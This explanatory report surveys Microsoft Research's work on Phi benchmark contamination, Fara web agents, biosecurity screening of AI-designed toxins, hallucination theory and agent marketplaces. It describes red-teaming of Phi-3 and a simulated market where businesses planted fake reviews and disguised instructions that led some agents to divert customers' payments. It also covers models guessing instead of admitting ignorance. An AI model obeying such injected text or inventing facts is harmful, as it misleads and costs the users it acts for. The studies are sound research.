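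The best-known outside test covered the next few Phi models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school-maths problems. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In timed trials, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. If a model did worse on GSM1k, it was therefore probably not because the new problems were harder.

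Zhang's group found that Phi models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, as did most models from the French company Mistral. The table shows how far scores fell with the standard prompt, which includes worked examples from GSM8k, and with an alternative prompt whose examples come from elsewhere. The "4k" and "128k" versions can take in different amounts of text.

| Model | GSM8k score, standard prompt | Change on GSM1k, standard prompt | Change on GSM1k, alternative prompt |
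|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | −5.1 points | −5.0 points |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7% | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4% | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | +1.2 | +0.8 |

The evidence is strong for phi-1.5 and phi-2. For the Phi-3 models, how far the scores fall depends heavily on the prompt, and the smallest falls could be due to chance.

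GSM1k can show that a score was too high, but not why. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop further on GSM1k, which suggests that some had partly memorised GSM8k. The correlation was only 0.36, though, and there were clear exceptions. Developers can also inflate a score without training on the benchmark's questions, by collecting training data that resembles them or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. Phi-1's results make the use of similar training data especially plausible for the Phi family. A model whose score drops may still be able to reason. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, not far behind a version of Llama 2 with more than 25 times as many parameters.

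GSM1k came out before Phi-4. Abdin's group filtered Phi-4's training data, removing text that shared runs of 13 words, or many runs of 7, with questions from 20 benchmarks. The filter caught a puzzle about the weight of some oarsmen even though the training version asked for a different quantity. But the group admits that such filters can miss a rephrased question. This is a bigger problem for Phi-4 than for most models, because other models rewrote so much of its training text. If a teacher model had learned a test question, it could produce a version that no word-matching filter would catch.

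The American maths competitions of November 2024 were a better check, because they took place after the group had collected all its training data. Phi-4 beat much larger models on them, and each of the three final candidates for release averaged more than 89 points out of 150. The group chose among the three before measuring the chosen model's score, although it had already seen the scores of the other two. Contamination can't explain this result, so Phi-4 really was good at competition maths. But the competitions had only 78 different questions, and they didn't test science or programming.

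Abdin's group also wrote an internal benchmark, PhiBench, with original questions on a wider range of skills, such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs. Phi-4 scored 56.2% on it, behind GPT-4o mini at 58.7% and GPT-4o at 72.4%, although Phi-4 had beaten GPT-4o on both GPQA and MATH. The group had used PhiBench to make decisions about Phi-4's training, which, if anything, should have raised its score. Phi-4's maths scores were sound, but its lead over GPT-4o on well-known benchmarks was a poor guide to its general ability.

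### Small models with large teachers

Microsoft used output from OpenAI's models to train every generation of Phi. GPT-3.5 generated the textbooks for phi-1, GPT-4o helped to train Phi-4, and o3-mini generated the reasoning demonstrations. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier Phi models largely "distill" GPT-4, meaning that they reproduce some of the larger model's abilities.

Phi models take little compute to run, regardless of how they were trained. But the 770 GPU-hours for phi-1's main training run exclude the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which supplied the textbooks and ratings. The Phi papers show that a small model can acquire some of a large model's skills with little compute once the large model exists, but not that anyone could have skipped building the large model.

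Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on some benchmarks, including GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%). This was possible because the group added information that a single GPT-4o response lacks, by taking majority votes over many answers to the same question, running code to see whether it worked, and using pivotal token search with known answers.

Facts are harder to fit into a small model. Phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked about a made-up person with a plausible name. The group trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, which slightly lowered its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Abdin and colleagues reasonably defend this choice, since the benchmark gave more credit to a model that always guessed.

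### Breaking and fixing Phi-3

Anyone can download the Phi models, so Microsoft can't count on its own servers to block harmful requests. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for training Phi-3 to behave safely. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it with DPO and ran safety benchmarks. Microsoft's AI Red Team then looked for ways to make the model misbehave, and the developers used the weaknesses it found to assemble data for the next round.

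Haider and colleagues concluded that repeating the cycle "significantly reduced" harmful output in a range of scenarios. The Phi-4 report gives a rough comparison with other models. GPT-4o played a user trying to get past each model's safeguards and then graded the replies. Phi-4 gave at least slightly harmful replies in 7.3% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 in 11.1%, compared with 13% for Llama 3 8B and 15.6% for an early Mistral model. These figures compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of the cycle. Phi-4 did worse than Llama 3 on one task, continuing a harmful text, with serious failures in 3.6% of cases compared with 1.3%.

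### Fara and the computer-using agent

AI Frontiers applied the same approach to agents that use a web browser. The internet is full of text but has very few records of people clicking through websites, and paying people to make them is slow and expensive. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) had AI systems make these records instead.

One model invented tasks based on real web pages, such as booking cinema tickets. Two agents attempted each task, one planning and the other operating the browser. Three automatic checkers then discarded the failures. This produced about 145,000 records of successful attempts at roughly $1 each. The checkers agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

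Microsoft trained Fara-7B on these records, starting from an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Fara-7B works only from screenshots and outputs actions such as a click at a given point. Microsoft also trained it to stop at "critical points", such as just before a purchase.

On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Fara-7B succeeded 73.5% of the time at an average cost of 2.5 cents per task. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded about 91% of the time but cost 32 cents per task. On Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark, Fara-7B succeeded 34.1% of the time and the GPT-5 agent 57.7%. GPT-4o judged the WebVoyager results. When the company Browserbase had people judge Fara-7B on the same tasks, the model's success rate was 62%. The other models also scored lower with human judges, so the automatic judge overstated success rates generally, not just Fara-7B's.

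The successor came in June 2026. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, replaced the pair of agents with a single one based on GPT-5.4. They built six imitation websites, including an email service and a calendar, where an agent could practise sending messages without contacting real people. Because the group controlled each site's database, it could check what the agent had changed. Fara-1.5 can continue past a critical point if the user approves.

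The model comes in three sizes, and the larger ones score higher. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 86.6% on WebVoyager and 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, reached 89.3% and 72.3%, and took about five days to train on 64 GPUs. Its teacher, GPT-5.4, was still well ahead on Online-Mind2Web, at 83.4%. On the lab's own benchmark of less common tasks, the largest version got the right final result only 40.2% of the time.

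Training on imitation sites carries over to real ones. In a separate experiment, the group built copies of four websites from WebVoyager, including GitHub and Apple's, and training on the copies raised a model's success rate on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%.

Fara-1.5's most impressive safety score deserves the same suspicion as phi-1's HumanEval score. All three sizes of the model refused all 111 harmful tasks in a benchmark that the lab had published with Fara-7B. But the training data included reworded variants of those tasks, which the lab had generated to teach the models to recognise harmful requests in general. A perfect score on the original tasks can't show whether the models learned to do that.

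## What has Microsoft Research found about the risks of AI?

Research on AI risk reaches Microsoft's policies partly through people who work on both. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, was the founding chair of Aether, the company's AI ethics committee. MSR also has a group called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), whose members include Hanna Wallach, who wants AI tests to draw on social science.

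### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order genes from companies that make DNA. These companies use software to check orders for genes that encode dangerous proteins, such as toxins. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a biosecurity workshop, Horvitz wondered whether freely available AI tools for designing proteins could defeat that software. He and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, found that the tools could. The project came from Horvitz's office rather than an MSR lab, but MSR publicised it.

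In the first test, screening at two large companies missed up to 100% of the redesigned versions of one toxin, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) then ran a much larger study, published in Science as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

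The software's developers then patched it. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after the patches, the tools detected an average of 97% of the designs that computer measures rated as more likely to work. Some tools were weaker than this average, so a company using one of them could miss more than 3% of these designs. The 100% failure in the first test concerned a single toxin, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the patches helped.

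Horvitz's team kept the work secret until the patches were in wide use, as security researchers do when they find a serious flaw in software. For ten months it worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. When the team consulted experts on how much to publish, some wanted everything released so that other researchers could repeat the work, while some feared giving instructions to an attacker. Under the compromise described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, stating who they are and what they want the data for. A committee of experts reviews each request, and the most hazardous material has the tightest controls. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

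Restricted access makes the results harder to check, but it is still better than the arrangement for *Sparks*, which gave outsiders no way to test the same version of GPT-4. Independent checking matters here because several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell DNA or develop screening software. They were well placed to fix the problem but also had an interest in showing that they had fixed it.

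The study's main limitation is that nobody made the proteins. Computer models predicted which designs might still be harmful, but a protein predicted to work may do nothing when it is made. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched software. Attempts to order dangerous genes seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins.

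In July 2026 the team published a harder test of the patched tools, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four tools performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the tools recognise dangerous genes largely by their resemblance to known ones, and Wittmann and colleagues expect this approach to become less effective as design software improves. They want screening that predicts what a gene would do and considers who is ordering it, but no such system is ready for use.

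Horvitz takes a similar view of AI risk in general. He told Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that almost all major scientific advances can be used for good or harm. He expects some of AI's greatest benefits to be in medicine and the life sciences, and he wants companies and governments to invest in safeguards as they develop the technology. He counts regulation and an informed public among these safeguards, along with technical fixes. He also expects new weaknesses to keep appearing, including in areas of biology other than proteins. The DNA study supports his claim that people can find and repair such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But its patches only had to reach a fairly small number of companies, and a comparable fix for a model that anyone can download would be much harder to distribute.

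### Why language models invent facts

Language models often state things that are plausible but false, which researchers call hallucinations. In one case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted legal research that cited invented court decisions. Adam Kalai, working at MSR, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict text well will sometimes hallucinate.

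The condition in their title is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to statements. In a calibrated model, the statements generated with a certain probability have, on average, the same probability of appearing in the kind of text the model was trained on. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day.

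The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of facts seen exactly once, so about half of all future lunch reports will be new to the model. If the model is calibrated, about half of the lunches it describes must also be ones it has never read about. But it can't tell which of these lunches really happened, and there are vastly more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of the new lunches it describes will be invented.

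In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (F/H) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. C measures the model's miscalibration, from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1. F is the number of facts of this type, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods.

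In an example with invented numbers, a million documents each report one lunch, and 500,000 of the lunches appear only once, so M is 0.5. If there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 300/100,000, or 0.003. The last term is 7/1,000, or 0.007. C is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, so it must invent at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 49% of the lunches it reports. If C is 0.2, the minimum falls to 29%.

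Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors and that nobody gives the model a misleading prompt. Real conditions are worse, so these assumptions don't weaken their conclusion. The conclusion depends more on the assumption that every statement missing from the training text is, on average, equally likely to turn up later. People have habits, and a model that learned them could guess some lunches correctly. If statements are still equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people repeat them, the third term has to be multiplied by n. In the example, it would rise from 0.003 to 3,000, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that adds new lower bounds, also points out that this version guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

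The theorem doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the titles of published papers usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The theorem also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may be too small to store every reference, which fits the trouble the small Phi models had with facts.

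A model that may decline to answer can also avoid the bound. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" whenever it finds nothing never invents a fact. It isn't calibrated, though, because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in ordinary text. If it says this half the time, C is about 0.5, which cancels the M of 0.5 in the earlier example and leaves no minimum hallucination rate. Post-training can make a model more like this by teaching it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

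### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai later moved to OpenAI and wrote a sequel with Vempala and two OpenAI researchers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that respond to questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model with no post-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

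Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of statements, half true and half random errors, and it accepts those to which it gives a high enough probability. Its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus small corrections like those in the first theorem. If nothing in the training text helps it tell true birthdays from false ones, it will sort badly and so must also write many false birthdays.

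Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, yet hallucinations survive it. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When Kalai's group asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the group checked, including GPQA and a version of MATH, gave no credit for declining to answer. The Phi-4 developers had met the same problem on SimpleQA.

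The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper says 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and should decline.

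The arithmetic is sound, and it is hard to see why a developer would want a test that penalizes honesty. But the paper's argument is based on incentives, and it includes no experiment showing that models trained under the new scoring would hallucinate less. The effect would also depend on how closely developers tune their models to benchmark scores, which few disclose.

### A market of agents

AI agents can spend a user's money badly, as well as mislead the user with invented facts. AI Frontiers studied this spending risk before its move to MAI. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses in the experiments were invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors.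 The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each customer wanted certain items at a low price, along with features such as outdoor seating. The purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise. If a customer wanted outdoor seating and a dish that cost $10 on average, paying $9 for the dish left her $11 better off at a restaurant with outdoor seating and $9 worse off at one without it.

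When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than they would have by choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its figure probably understates what it could do. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

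All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. Bansal and colleagues say that this gives the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. That overstates the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even that is a large advantage, and in a real market it would encourage businesses to spend money on replying faster instead of on better food or lower prices. These percentages don't show how much money the bias cost customers, because taking the first offer harms them only when a later one would have been better.

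The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the agents, with methods ranging from fake awards and reviews to text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and false instructions often diverted all of their customers' payments to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 was still one of the models most likely to take the first offer, a weakness that a developer who tested only for manipulation would have missed.

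These were simple agents built on 2025 models, and newer models may compare offers more carefully. The market was also static, so customers didn't return to restaurants they liked and dishonest businesses never got a bad reputation. In real markets, fear of a bad reputation is one of the main things that discourage cheating. Bansal's group recommends that agents assist people instead of replacing them when the stakes are high, much as Fara stops before a purchase. In Microsoft Research's outlook for 2026, Saleema Amershi, who led the project, said the lab would next work on rules of behaviour and oversight for such markets.

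### Critical thinking at work

Human oversight helps only if people pay attention to what the AI produces. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at MSR surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI in their jobs at least once a week. The workers described 936 real tasks. For each, they said whether they had thought critically, how much effort this took compared with doing the task without AI, and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI.

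Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said that thinking critically took less effort with AI. Their effort also shifted from finding information and producing a first draft to checking the AI's answers, fitting them into their work and overseeing the task as a whole. Some skipped the checks because they were short of time or didn't know enough about the subject to spot a mistake.

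The survey did not measure anyone's skill, so it can't show that AI made people worse at thinking. Citing older research on automation, Lee and colleagues warn that workers who leave routine tasks to a machine may lose the practice they need for difficult ones. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well people reason without AI, before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

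The link between confidence and thinking is also only a correlation. Trust in AI may make people careless, but people may also trust it most on tasks where they have seen it do well and where checking every answer would waste time. The survey accounted for the type of task, which removes part of this problem. But workers had to remember how hard they had thought, and someone who has just finished a job quickly with AI may mistake saved effort for a lack of thought.
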